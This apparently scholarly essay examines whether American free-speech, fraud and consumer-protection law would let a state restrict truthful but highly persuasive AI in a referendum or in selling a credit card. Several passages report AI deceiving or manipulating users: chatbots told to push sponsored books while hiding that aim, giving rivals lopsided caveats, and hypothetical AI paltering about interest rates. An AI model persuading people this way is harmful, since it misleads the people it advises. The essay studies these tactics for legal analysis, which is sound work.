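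To ban false political claims, officials would have to decide what is true. They may be more competent to judge how persuasive an AI is, because they could measure it with a randomised experiment like those of Hackenburg and colleagues, and the result would be the same whichever side they favoured. But no experiment can show how much persuasion is too much, or whether the voters who changed their minds were wrong to do so.

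The government's motives are the bigger worry, especially when the stakes are high. A government that calls a referendum usually wants a particular result. If it is losing with a week to go, it has a strong incentive to rule that its opponents' AI is too convincing and that its allies' AI is only informative. Scanlon argued in 1978 that advertising should be treated differently, partly because governments are less likely to take sides between companies than between political or religious views. There is therefore less reason to distrust the government's motives in variant (c), where the AI sells a credit card.

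Higher stakes also make inaction more harmful, so they can strengthen both the case for a rule and the reasons to distrust the people who apply it. One response is for a legislature to pass a rule long before any campaign that applies to both sides and leaves officials as little discretion as possible. Mill's argument about infallibility has less force against such a rule, because nobody has to assume that either side is wrong. Godfrey-Smith opposes government action against misinformation and says that he does not much trust the people who would balance free expression against its harms. But he allows that elections, like trials, may need fixed procedures for presenting information. People can usually say elsewhere what they can't say in those settings.

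In variant (d), the state is the persuader. The reasons for distrusting it are strongest here, because it is trying to influence the judgement that voters are supposed to pass on its plans. But the persuasion principle does not protect voters from this, because it limits what a government may suppress, not what it may argue.

### Answering an AI

Courts and scholars often express the third premise as a "marketplace of ideas", in which truth tends to win if everyone may compete. Many scholars now doubt this. In *What Lies Ahead?*, Weinstein (2020) reports the legal scholar Joseph Blocher's conclusion that the model is "in trouble", partly because open competition does not reliably deliver truth. Brandeis's version is more careful because it requires time for an answer. A voter who talks to the AI the evening before the referendum may hear no answer before she votes.

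Having little time to reply weakens the usual remedy of more speech, but it doesn't by itself create an emergency in Brandeis's sense. He also required that the speech threaten a serious evil, and a government that asks voters to choose between two options can hardly treat either choice as an evil.

Suppose first that only one side has the best AI. In the 2026 experiments, AI moved opinion nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did. If a voter talked to both and the two effects simply offset each other, the canvasser would substantially counter the AI, undoing about half of its effect.

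Numbers are a bigger problem for the canvassers than skill. If a tenth of the five million voters accepted the AI's offer, it would hold 500,000 conversations. The canvassers in the experiment had typically held about 10,000 each over their working lives, so to match the AI, the other side would have to hold as many conversations in a few weeks as fifty of them had in their careers so far. It could also use broadcasts, posters and the press, which reach many more people but can't reply to what each of them says. The other side can still respond with more speech, but most of it won't be in the conversational form that the experiments found so effective.

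Suppose both sides have equally good AI, and each system persuades a random tenth of voters to talk to it. The gains should roughly cancel, but only 1% of voters would talk to both systems, while 18% would talk to just one. Of every nineteen voters the campaigns reached, eighteen would hear a superb case for one side and no matching reply. The real overlap would probably be larger, since someone willing to talk to one AI is more likely to talk to the other. Even so, the effects on the vote could balance while many voters heard only one side's AI. Mill expected people to correct their errors by listening to what others could say against them, which requires the same person to hear both sides.

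An AI's answer can be very effective when it does reach the right person, as the corrections were in experiments by Costello and colleagues. Better persuasion may also help the truth when both sides must be accurate, since the truthful model in those experiments argued much more effectively against conspiracy theories than for them. The third premise therefore depends less on how persuasive AI becomes than on who can use it and whether voters hear both sides.

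The state can address unequal access to persuasive AI without censorship. Even in 1972 Scanlon allowed the state to ensure a fair distribution of access to the means of expression. A legislature could pay for the weaker side's AI, or arrange for every voter who agrees to talk with one campaign's AI to be invited to talk with the other's. Both measures add speech and leave both campaigns free to argue. Dawood (2025) asks whether American law can correct imbalances of power over speech without violating the First Amendment, and points out that scholars have paid less attention to listeners than to speakers.

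### Strauss's qualifications

Strauss allows exceptions to the persuasion principle when the consequences of following it would be too severe. He thinks the autonomy rationale can identify those cases without an open-ended weighing of costs and benefits. His comparison with lying suggests how, since most people would accept a lie that prevents a murder but not one told to steer a friend towards a better job. The test is hard to apply in less extreme cases, and as Harvard Political Review points out, people seldom agree on how much harm a given piece of speech does.

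Losing one referendum to a better-argued campaign would not meet this test, for the same reason that it isn't one of Brandeis's emergencies. A more plausible candidate is a long series of votes in which whoever controls the best AI always wins. Elections would then measure access to computing power more than public opinion. It is unclear whether Scanlon's 1972 principle permits a government to count this as a harm. It might, because the complaint is about who holds power and doesn't require anyone to have a false belief. But that power would come entirely from voters finding the AI's arguments convincing, and the principle was meant to exclude effects that work through a listener's own judgement.

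Strauss's other qualification is that the principle has a libertarian bias. It applies only to wrongs by the government and gives too little weight to comparable wrongs by private parties. If suppressing an argument is wrong because it controls the material people can reason with, a company that controls the same material may be doing a similar wrong. The developer in variant (e) is an example. It could also sell its most persuasive model to one campaign and refuse the other. The persuasion principle does not restrain the developer in either case, and it may well prevent the government from restraining it.

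Private power over persuasion matters more for AI than it did for pamphlets, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems. But officials still have a stake in the result, so voters have to worry about both the companies and the government. A rule that restrained the companies would also give the government a new power over political argument.

### A ban on being too convincing

The best defence of the persuasion principle is to consider what the law could punish without it. Athens tried Socrates for impiety and for corrupting the young with his teaching, and executed him. Mill believed that the court honestly found him guilty. The corruption charge was, in effect, that he had persuaded too many people of the wrong things. A law against excessive persuasion would let prosecutors bring the same charge, using opinion surveys as evidence.

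A law that restricted speech for being too persuasive would catch many speakers whom few people would want to stop. A good science teacher may change the minds of most of a class in one term. A doctor who warns a town about its water needs to be convincing. Dissidents especially depend on persuasion, because they often have no other way to oppose a government that has police and money.

Strong arguments also tend to persuade more than weak ones, so a limit on persuasion would most restrict the side with the better case. The truthful model that Costello and colleagues tested lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points when it argued against them and raised it by 4.6 points when it argued for them. A law banning any AI conversation that moves the average listener by more than 10 points would have stopped the model from debunking the theories but let it promote them.

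There is also no obvious place to set the limit. An official would have to decide that 10 points is acceptable and 11 is not, or that an AI may be as persuasive as a good canvasser but no better. Any such limit would restrict how convinced the public may become of something true, and the official setting it would usually have a preference about the vote.

A legislature could avoid part of this objection by restricting only machines. That would protect the teacher, the doctor and Socrates, but not a dissident group with no canvassers or advertising budget, because a cheap AI that argues well is most useful to people who have no other way of reaching the public. Limiting an AI's speed or message length would avoid another part, because no official would have to measure how convinced anyone was. But the legislature would still be acting out of fear that people would find the AI's arguments convincing,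 which is the motive that Strauss's principle forbids.

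## When US courts let the state restrict persuasive speech

American courts have adopted much of the persuasion principle, but they allow exceptions. A state law restricting the AI in the test case would have to fall under one of them.

### Incitement

In the 1960s a Ku Klux Klan leader invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The reporter's film showed twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, burning a cross. The leader told them that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, there might have to be some "revengeance". He also announced a march on Congress. Ohio convicted him of advocating crime as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

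In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed Clarence Brandenburg's conviction and overruled *Whitney v. California* (1927). It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action.

Under this test, a speaker's persuasive skill matters only to how likely the audience is to act. If an AI urged an angry crowd to burn down a polling station that night, its skill would help prosecutors show that the crowd was likely to do it. The AI in the test case urges people to vote a certain way, and because voting is lawful, its skill is irrelevant, even on the morning of the referendum.

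Persuasiveness mattered more under older tests. Justice William O. Douglas, in a separate opinion in *Brandenburg*, recalled a First World War case in which the Court upheld a conviction over anti-war articles because the newspaper circulated "where a little breath would be enough to kindle a flame". In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Court weighed the gravity of the feared evil, discounted by its improbability. Under that formula, more convincing speakers are easier to punish because they make the evil more probable.

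Douglas objected that the threats in such cases were "often loud but always puny", which carries little weight if the speaker is a superhuman persuader. But he also quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, whose argument does not depend on the speaker being weak. Holmes wrote that "every idea is an incitement" and that "eloquence may set fire to reason". He thought that if a belief in proletarian dictatorship was destined to win over the dominant forces in the community, free speech meant letting it prevail.

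### Fear that speech might persuade

Twenty years after Strauss described the persuasion principle, the Court came close to stating it in a case about selling drugs to doctors.

Drug companies send sales representatives, called detailers, to doctors' offices to promote their products. Pharmacies record what each doctor prescribes, and many sell these records to firms that analyse them and lease the results to drug companies. A detailer who knows a doctor's prescribing habits can tell whether a visit is worthwhile and how best to present the drug. In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them to market drugs, unless the doctor consented. Researchers, insurers, journalists and the state could still use them.

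Vermont's reasons closely resemble those a legislature might give for restricting persuasive AI. The state found that debate about medicines was often one-sided, because brand-name companies could pay for expensive campaigns, and that doctors had no time to research the market themselves. The records made detailing more effective, partly by letting detailers tailor their presentations to each doctor's preferences and attitudes. Vermont did not claim that the detailers said anything false or misleading.

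In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that marketing changes what doctors prescribe only by convincing them. Except in circumstances very different from Vermont's, he added, "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." He cited *Brandenburg* in support of that reservation.

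Kennedy compared Vermont to a state that tried to reverse a trend in public opinion by banning campaign slogans, picket signs or daytime marches. People could still express the unwelcome view, but they would lose an effective way of doing so. A law that let a campaign argue but barred it from using AI would be open to the same objection.

The Court found that the Vermont law also discriminated in practice against a particular viewpoint, because the state could use prescribing records to promote cheaper generic drugs while drug company sales representatives could not use them to promote brand-name ones. A better-drafted AI law could avoid this weakness. Restricting both sides' AI in a referendum, for example, would at least be more even-handed.

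The state might also point out that the Court called doctors a "sophisticated and experienced" audience, and that many voters are not. But it would be strange for a court to hold that voters are too unsophisticated to hear a political argument about a question they are allowed to decide.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, saw the law as ordinary regulation of business. He argued that it only deprived companies of data that could help them write better sales messages, and didn't stop anyone from saying anything. He worried that strict review of such laws would hand decisions about economic policy to judges. Under his approach, courts might uphold a law that stopped campaigns from buying data about voters. But such a law would do little to weaken a persuasive AI, since tailoring arguments to individuals made them only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments.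 The dissent also doesn't support restricting the AI's arguments themselves, because Breyer accepted that the First Amendment tightly limits restrictions on "core" political speech.

### Would superhuman persuasion be an exception?

Kennedy cited *Brandenburg*, which suggests that his reservation was about incitement, where the state may act because speech is about to persuade people to commit crimes. If so, it does not cover the test case. But his words are broader, and a state could argue that an AI that out-argues every human being is very far from a visit by a drug salesman.

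The size of AI's persuasive effect would probably not be enough on its own to justify restricting its speech. Vermont told the Court that marketing had a "strong influence" on what doctors prescribed, and the Court treated this as a reason to distrust the law. If fear of persuasion is an improper reason for restricting speech, it remains improper when the fear is greater. Most of AI's effect on opinion also wore off within ten months, so the experiments don't show anything like an irresistible speaker.

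A state could argue instead that the conditions behind the doctrine have changed. Wu writes in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* that judges developed modern free-speech law when speech was scarce, and so assumed that the main threat to it was a government punishing speakers. He argues that listeners' attention is now scarce, and that people can suppress speech by "flooding" an audience with more of it. A campaign that holds 500,000 conversations in a few weeks might crowd out its rivals this way. But Wu's argument is about who gets heard, and an unpersuasive AI that sent voters millions of messages would crowd out its rivals too. And the AI in the test case takes up a voter's attention only if the voter agrees to talk to it.

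There is also some precedent for considering a speaker's skill. The Supreme Court has let states stop lawyers from soliciting accident victims in person, but it refused to extend that rule to accountants. Justia's *Governmental Regulation of Communications Industries* quotes the Court's reasoning that accountants are not "trained in the art of persuasion" and that their business clients are "far less susceptible to manipulation" than an accident victim. A company may well have trained its AI to persuade. But these cases concern professionals selling their services face to face, sometimes to people in distress, whereas a voter at home can end the conversation. The Court made much the same point when Vermont complained that drug sales representatives were harassing doctors, saying that doctors could decline to meet them.

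To make an exception for AI, a court would therefore probably need more than evidence that the AI persuaded voters. It might need evidence, for example, that voters could not follow the arguments or felt unable to leave the conversation.

### Truthful advertising

*Sorrell* concerned marketing, which the Court has traditionally protected less than political speech. If a state may not suppress truthful advertising for being persuasive, it will have even more trouble suppressing truthful campaign speech for the same reason.

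This protection is fairly recent. Until the mid-1970s, the Court did not apply the First Amendment to advertising at all. In 1976 it struck down Virginia's ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs, mainly because consumers needed the information. In *Central Hudson* (1980), it set out four steps for judging restrictions on commercial speech:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not be misleading. Otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it.
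2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting the speech.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

The case arose during an energy crisis, when New York banned electric utilities from encouraging people to use more electricity. The Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and that advertising increased demand. The ban failed at the fourth step because New York could instead have required the utilities to tell customers about using electricity efficiently.

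The Court briefly took a more lenient view in *Posadas* (1986), when it upheld Puerto Rico's ban on advertising casinos to its own residents. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the legislature could decide for itself whether warnings would work as well as a ban. He reasoned that advertising could induce residents to gamble even if they already knew the risks.

Ten years later, in *44 Liquormart*, the Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising the price of alcohol and abandoned the approach it had taken in *Posadas*. The justices agreed on the result but not on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the leading opinion, wrote that bans on truthful advertising usually rest on the "offensive assumption that the public will respond 'irrationally' to the truth". Justice Clarence Thomas went further and thought a state could never keep buyers ignorant in order to "manipulate their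 choices in the marketplace".

A state would need Rehnquist's reasoning in *Posadas* to restrict the AI in the test case. That reasoning accounts for the fact that people can have accurate information, understand it and still be led by a skilled persuader to do something they otherwise would not. But the Court has rejected that reasoning even for gambling and alcohol.

In variant (c), the AI sells a credit card instead of promoting a political position. Suppose a state bans using conversational AI to sell credit cards. The sale is lawful and the AI is truthful, so the First Amendment protects the conversations. Preventing unmanageable debt is probably a substantial interest, and a study of borrowers might show that the ban advances it. The state would most likely lose at the fourth step, because it could instead require the AI to explain the cost of borrowing, or require that customers get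 a few days to change their minds.

AI may even make that step harder for the state. In *Central Hudson*, the alternative to a ban was for the utility to provide some extra information. Today a state could offer borrowers an AI adviser that argued against taking the card, and experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest it could be very effective. The main limitation is that few borrowers might consult it.

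### Manipulation without information

In *Manipulative Marketing and the First Amendment* (2015), Berman reads these cases more narrowly. He argues that the Court has become stricter only with laws that keep information from consumers, and has been more willing to let states protect the fairness of a sale. In *44 Liquormart*, Stevens said that rules against "misleading, deceptive, or aggressive" sales practices deserve less strict review. In *Sorrell*, Kennedy objected that Vermont's law had no "neutral justification", such as preventing fraud. When Berman wrote, the Court had never directly considered advertising that contains no information.

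He defines manipulative marketing as "noninformational marketing that seeks to take advantage of consumers' cognitive weaknesses and biases". The Marlboro Man advertisements sold cigarettes by associating them with independence and sex appeal. In one experiment, a clothing shop sprayed vanilla scent in its women's section, and sales there doubled. Neither technique involves a claim that anyone could check, so courts cannot call it false. The Court's reason for protecting advertising was that it gives consumers information, and these techniques give them none.

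Berman would keep some protection for such marketing, because people communicate through music, humour and stories as well as facts, and manipulation is a matter of degree. He would have courts apply a modified *Central Hudson* test. A government would have to show that the product is harmful and that the marketing exploits a weakness in how people decide, but not that the restriction would lead fewer people to buy the product, because the aim is to let them choose freely. The restriction should remove as little information as possible, preferably none.

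He admits that it is unclear how courts should measure manipulation or how many people an advertisement must mislead. *Sorrell* is another obstacle, because Kennedy listed "catchy jingles" among his examples of truthful advertising that a state could not ban. This suggests that the Court protects at least some methods that add little information.

In a 2021 article for the William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal's *Algorithms and the Bill of Rights*, the legal scholar Helen Norton argues that manipulation harms people in ways that coercion and deception do not. She considers the government's interest in preventing those harms strong enough to justify suitably tailored rules, even if courts treat the manipulation as speech. Her argument is broader than Berman's because it doesn't depend on the speech being commercial or empty of information.

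Norton also suggests that manipulative interfaces, data collection and the use of algorithms may be conduct that the First Amendment doesn't cover. Vermont similarly argued that selling prescribing records was conduct, and a lower court had treated such records as a commodity like beef jerky. The Supreme Court was sceptical but did not have to settle the point. Treating algorithms as conduct might help a state regulate how a campaign selects voters or when it contacts them, but it is a much less convincing basis for regulating the arguments that the AI then makes to those voters.

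Berman's theory doesn't fit the AI in the test case, which persuades in almost the opposite way from the advertising he criticises. He cites research suggesting that advertisers do better when they give less information, because information makes people think critically. In the 2026 contests, AI succeeded by supplying more information. If every claim is true, as in the test case, the AI's speech is very close to the kind the Court has protected in the advertising cases. His theory would give a state more power over an AI that flattered lonely customers before offering them a credit card, but banning flattery would not affect the main source of AI's advantage.

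A state could reply that claims that come too fast for anyone to take in are not really information, and that a long list may influence voters much as the vanilla scent influenced shoppers. Researchers could test this by giving one group ten strong arguments and another group the same ten plus thirty that are true but trivial. If the second group changed its mind more, the state would have evidence that adding trivial arguments exploits a bias.

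That evidence would help the state under Norton's theory and, in the case of the credit card, under Berman's. But cutting the list would deprive people of true statements they might have found useful. Requiring the AI to wait until a voter asks for more would remove less information than capping the number of claims.

Berman's theory also draws on the lower protection courts give commercial speech, so it offers much less support for a law about referendums. In a political case, a state relying on Norton's argument would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

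### The test case under strict scrutiny

Suppose a legislature responds to the test case with a law covering the eight weeks before a referendum. During that time, no campaign on either side may use an AI to talk to voters if tests show that it changes opinions more than a professional canvasser does.

The First Amendment probably protects the conversations in the test case. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that the standard principles apply to AI because restricting it can affect the rights of human speakers and listeners. The test case involves both, since a campaign group is using the AI to reach voters.

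The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech, such as bribery and incitement, whether they come from a person or AI. Justia's *Government Restraint of Content of Expression* describes these categories as narrow and well defined. Truthful political persuasion is not one of them. The Supreme Court refused in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) to remove protection from false statements in general, so it is unlikely to remove it from true statements because they are convincing.

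Strict scrutiny almost certainly applies, because the law singles out speech about a referendum and aims to stop voters from being persuaded by what they hear. Its equal treatment of both campaigns would help the state, but the Supreme Court looked beyond the wording of Vermont's law to its purpose and practical effect. If only one side had an AI that exceeded the limit, the referendum law would burden only that side.

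The legislature might try to avoid strict scrutiny by capping the length of all automated messages, whatever their subject. Kennedy anticipated this tactic with the example of a government that wants to stop a particular demonstration and so requires two years' notice for every parade. Although the rule would look neutral, he wrote, its purpose and its unjustified burden on speech would make it unconstitutional. A cap on message length would be more likely to survive if the legislature had evidence that voters could not follow the messages, rather than just a complaint that the messages persuaded them.

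The state could not claim a compelling interest in preventing voters from being persuaded, because *Sorrell* rules that out. It could claim an interest in giving the weaker campaign a fairer chance, but in campaign-spending cases the Court has refused to let the government restrict some speakers to make others relatively louder.

Protecting the integrity of elections is a more promising interest. Courts readily accept it when the threat is fraud or intimidation, but the test case involves neither. The state would have to show that the conversations damaged voters' ability to decide. Under Tarsney's standard, it might do this by showing that most of the voters the AI won over returned to their earlier choice on reflection, which a court might accept as evidence that the AI had interfered with their judgement. The state would have little to object to besides the election result if most of those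 voters stood by their new view.

**Is the law narrowly tailored?** Even with that evidence, this law would probably fail the test. It measures harm by persuasiveness, so it would ban an AI that left voters well informed and allow a less persuasive one that confused them. It also would not cover television advertisements or newspaper campaigns, even if they overloaded voters in the same way.

The state would also have to explain why gentler measures would not be enough, such as requiring a plain warning about what the AI was trying to do, making the AI pause between arguments, or paying for each voter to hear from the other side's AI. Warnings and strong replies both reduced AI's influence in experiments.

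The state's best answer would be that few voters would accept the second conversation. A trial in a local referendum could test this. If most voters accepted, and those who heard both sides decided much as they would have without any AI, the ban would be unnecessary. If hardly anyone accepted, the state could show that the alternative had failed, but it would be asking a court to silence a speaker because voters had chosen not to hear the other side.

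## Fraud and advertising law: falsehood, half-truths and unfairness

A swindler gets money by persuading people, so fraud law restricts speech because of its effect on listeners. American courts allow this, even though they usually forbid the government to restrict speech for fear that it will persuade, a rule known as the persuasion principle. In *Deception and the First Amendment*, Varat argues that deception can't simply be treated as conduct, like theft, because it works entirely through what it leads people to believe. He finds Strauss's explanation, that a liar takes control of another person's reasoning, more convincing. But he notes that personal charm, or the "overbearing persistence of a used car salesman", may do something similar without a lie. He warns that the persuasion principle would begin to crumble if the government could correct every imbalance of communicative power between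 speaker and listener.

Fraud law stops well short of that, because it requires much more than a persuasive speaker and a persuaded listener.

### The elements of fraud

In most American states, a person who sues for fraud has to prove five things:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact. This excludes true statements and most opinions and predictions.
2. The defendant knew it was false, or did not care whether it was true. An honest mistake is not fraud.
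3. The statement was material, meaning that it could have mattered to the decision. A car dealer who lies about his age has not defrauded the buyer.
4. The victim relied on the statement and was justified in doing so. Someone who saw through the lie and bought the car anyway has no claim.
5. The victim lost something as a result, usually money.

A claim against the AI in the test case fails at the first step. A campaign whose AI invented evidence would not have that defence, and it might also struggle at the second step. If it knew that its system often made inaccurate claims, as the most persuasive systems did in the 2025 experiments, and used it anyway, it could hardly claim to care about the truth.

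The federal mail, wire and bank fraud statutes do not mention materiality, but in the leading case, *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court read it into them because fraud had long required it at common law. Neder, a Florida property developer, bought land, resold it at inflated prices to partnerships he controlled, and borrowed against the higher prices without telling the banks. A falsehood is material if it tends to influence the listener's decision or is capable of doing so. It may also be material if the speaker knows that this listener cares about the subject, even if most people would not. An AI that has spent ten minutes learning what worries a customer will often know which subjects matter to that customer, so its falsehoods about them could be material on this second ground.

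The Court added that these federal crimes do not require proof of reliance or loss, because Congress prohibited the scheme whether or not it succeeded. The offence is therefore the same however skilled the swindler is.

*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) confirmed that someone who obtains money by lying about something material can commit federal fraud even if the victim receives full value. Stamatios Kousisis and the painting company he worked for won contracts on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia, partly by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. That business only passed on other suppliers' invoices for a fee. Pennsylvania got the repairs it had paid for, and the defendants argued that they had never meant to cause it any loss, but the Supreme Court upheld their convictions. By the same reasoning, a bank whose AI lied to sell a credit card could commit wire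 fraud even if the card was worth its annual fee.

### Why a vote is not property

The scheme must still aim at money or property, and the Court reads those words narrowly. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), officials closed two of the three lanes reserved for a New Jersey town at the George Washington Bridge to punish its mayor for refusing to endorse the governor. They claimed to be running a traffic study. Closing the lanes caused four days of gridlock, but the Court unanimously threw out the fraud convictions because the officials had not been trying to obtain property.

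A campaign that misleads a voter doesn't obtain property from her. She keeps her vote and casts it herself, but she loses a fair chance to decide on good information. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to treat even valuable economic information as property under the federal wire fraud statute.

Prosecutors have sometimes argued that a candidate who deceives voters is scheming to obtain the salary of the office. In *United States v. Ratcliff* (2007), they charged a Louisiana parish president on this theory, accusing him of lying about his campaign finances. A federal appeals court rejected the theory because the parish would have paid the salary to whoever won. The theory would not cover deception in a referendum, where no salary is at stake.

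Fraud law can apply, however, if the same AI asks for a donation. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers kept 85% of what they collected for Vietnam veterans, while allegedly telling donors that a significant share would reach the charity. The Supreme Court let the fraud case go ahead, though it said that not volunteering the size of their fee would not by itself be fraud. So telling a lie to get a ten-dollar donation for a referendum campaign may be fraud, even though telling the same lie to win a vote is not.

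### Lies that take nothing

A legislature might try to close this gap by punishing lies even when the liar gains no property. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) makes that very difficult. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who had never served in the military, told a public meeting that he was a retired marine who had won the Medal of Honor. Congress had made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and the Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

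Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, refused to create a general exception for false statements because doing so would let the government list subjects on which lying is a crime. He accepted that the state may punish lies told to obtain money or other valuable things, such as a job. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, would have allowed a narrower law, and observed that existing laws against lying usually require proof of specific harm. Congress rewrote the offence in 2013 to cover people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, which brought it much closer to fraud.

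Courts protect opinions even more strongly. Varat starts from the Supreme Court's statement that "there is no such thing as a false idea" under the First Amendment, and uses fortune-telling to show how far that principle extends. American courts have repeatedly struck down bans on telling fortunes for money unless the bans applied only to people who knew their predictions or claimed powers were false. Much of the argument in a referendum is also prediction. An AI's forecast that wages will fall after a Yes vote is probably protected unless the AI invents the evidence behind it.

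### Half-truths, silence and puffery

In variant (a), the AI palters, meaning that it misleads with true statements, which can still be fraud. The Supreme Court gave two examples of actionable half-truths in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). In one, a landowner tells a buyer about two roads planned near a property but omits a third that might run through it. In the other, a job applicant lists previous jobs and then "retirement", without mentioning that the retirement was a prison sentence for a $12 million bank fraud.

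Saying nothing is usually lawful. In 1815 a New Orleans merchant heard early that the war with Britain was over and bought tobacco from a seller who had not heard. The price soon rose by at least 30%. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the Supreme Court said that the buyer had no duty to share his news, though neither side could say or do anything to mislead the other. The main exceptions are relationships of trust, such as that of lawyer and client, and statutes that require disclosure. American lenders must state the cost of credit, for example, so the AI in variant (c) cannot leave out the interest rate.

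Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference in a 2024 securities case. A child who eats a whole cake and says nothing has made a pure omission, while one who tells his parents he had dessert has told a half-truth.

Some statutes do not cover half-truths. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a Chicago politician had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. When he later disputed the bill, he said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. Prosecutors charged him under a law against making false statements to influence certain financial institutions and agencies. The Court held unanimously that this law covers only false statements, and that a misleading statement may still be true. To stop an AI from deceiving people with true statements, a legislature therefore has to prohibit misleading statements as well as false ones.

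It also has to separate half-truths from ordinary advocacy. Suppose the campaign's AI tells a voter that a plan would cut taxes for 60% of households but omits that the rest would pay more. She may well conclude that nobody's taxes would rise, so the omission makes the true figure misleading. But the AI doesn't tell a half-truth merely by omitting the other side's best arguments. The opening notice names its sponsor, and a voter who knows she is listening to an advocate has no reason to expect balance.

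Puffery also falls outside fraud because it is boasting so vague that no sensible buyer would rely on it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when used alone. The court found it misleading when the chain ran it beside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with a rival's. The rival still lost the case because it had not shown that the slogan affected what customers bought. The rule depends on people discounting boasts, and it matters little for an AI that persuades mainly through specific claims.

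### Deception without a liar

Consumer law covers more conduct than fraud law because it drops several of the conditions for fraud. The Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and the misleading point matters to their choice. The agency does not have to show that the seller meant to deceive or that any particular customer relied on the claim. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or sick people, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

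The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression. Kraft told parents that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk, while imitation slices had hardly any. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements misled parents about calcium, and a federal appeals court upheld its order in 1992.

Paltering to sell a credit card is clearly deceptive under this test. Suppose the AI truthfully says that the card charges no interest for a year but lets customers think the rate will stay low, when it will jump to 29%. The FTC would not need to find a false sentence in the conversation. If the AI makes the later rate clear, however, the agency has no grounds to object under this test, even if the AI sells ten times as many cards as a human salesperson could. Deception depends on whether customers end up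 with a false belief, and high sales are not evidence of one.

The same trick is mostly lawful in the referendum. The FTC regulates trade, so it has no authority over a campaign group arguing about public policy. A law that extended the net-impression test to political argument would face strict scrutiny.

### Sponsored advice from a chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a case between honest selling and plain deception. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

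| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, told to hide its aim, no labels | 40.7% | 9.5% |

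The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

Hidden sponsorship of this kind is deceptive under existing American policy, because people give more weight to advice they believe is independent. Labels are the usual remedy, but they had little effect here, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance.

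The chatbots rarely invented claims. They almost always praised sponsored books lavishly, but they were also 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats to the other books, and they described those books more flatly. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this unequal treatment. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, and praise was too common for the study to isolate its effect. Still, it suggests that much of the influence came from methods that don't require a false claim.

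Under the net-impression test, the FTC could argue that even a labelled chatbot misleads people if it warns them about the weaknesses of every book except the sponsored ones. Even if each warning were accurate, together they would imply that the sponsored books had no comparable weaknesses, or that the chatbot had assessed all the books in the same way. This argument goes further than the Kraft case, which concerned a belief about the product itself, but it relies on the same principle. It would be weaker against an AI that openly works for one bank than against an assistant that people consult as an adviser.

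The harm from this persuasion is harder to judge. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, but hardly changed among people who had used the search page. Most of those who had kept a book still wanted it, which would count in the chatbot's favour under Tarsney's standard. However, Salvi and colleagues studied cheap ebooks in a single session, so their findings may not apply to products such as credit cards, which can cost their owners money for years.

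### When persuasion is unfair

The FTC may also act against practices that deceive nobody. Under a test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or damage to health, and a small harm to very many people may be enough. The agency's 1980 policy statement says that emotional harm ordinarily is not enough. On the second condition, it says that the agency generally expects consumers to protect themselves through their own choices, but may step in where a sales technique prevents them from making their own decisions effectively.

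The unfairness rule comes closer than any other American rule on selling to regulating persuasive power, because it does not require a falsehood. Suppose the truthful AI in variant (c) persuades 100,000 people to take the card, and 10,000 of them run up debts they cannot manage. That is a substantial injury. But the AI told them the interest rate and they could have refused, so the bank would argue that they could have avoided the injury. To rebut that argument, the agency would need evidence that customers could not absorb what the AI told them, or that its methods left them unable to decide. It could test a sample of customers on the cost of the card an hour after the conversation. If most understood the cost and wanted the card anyway, the unfairness claim would probably fail, even if many later regretted taking it.

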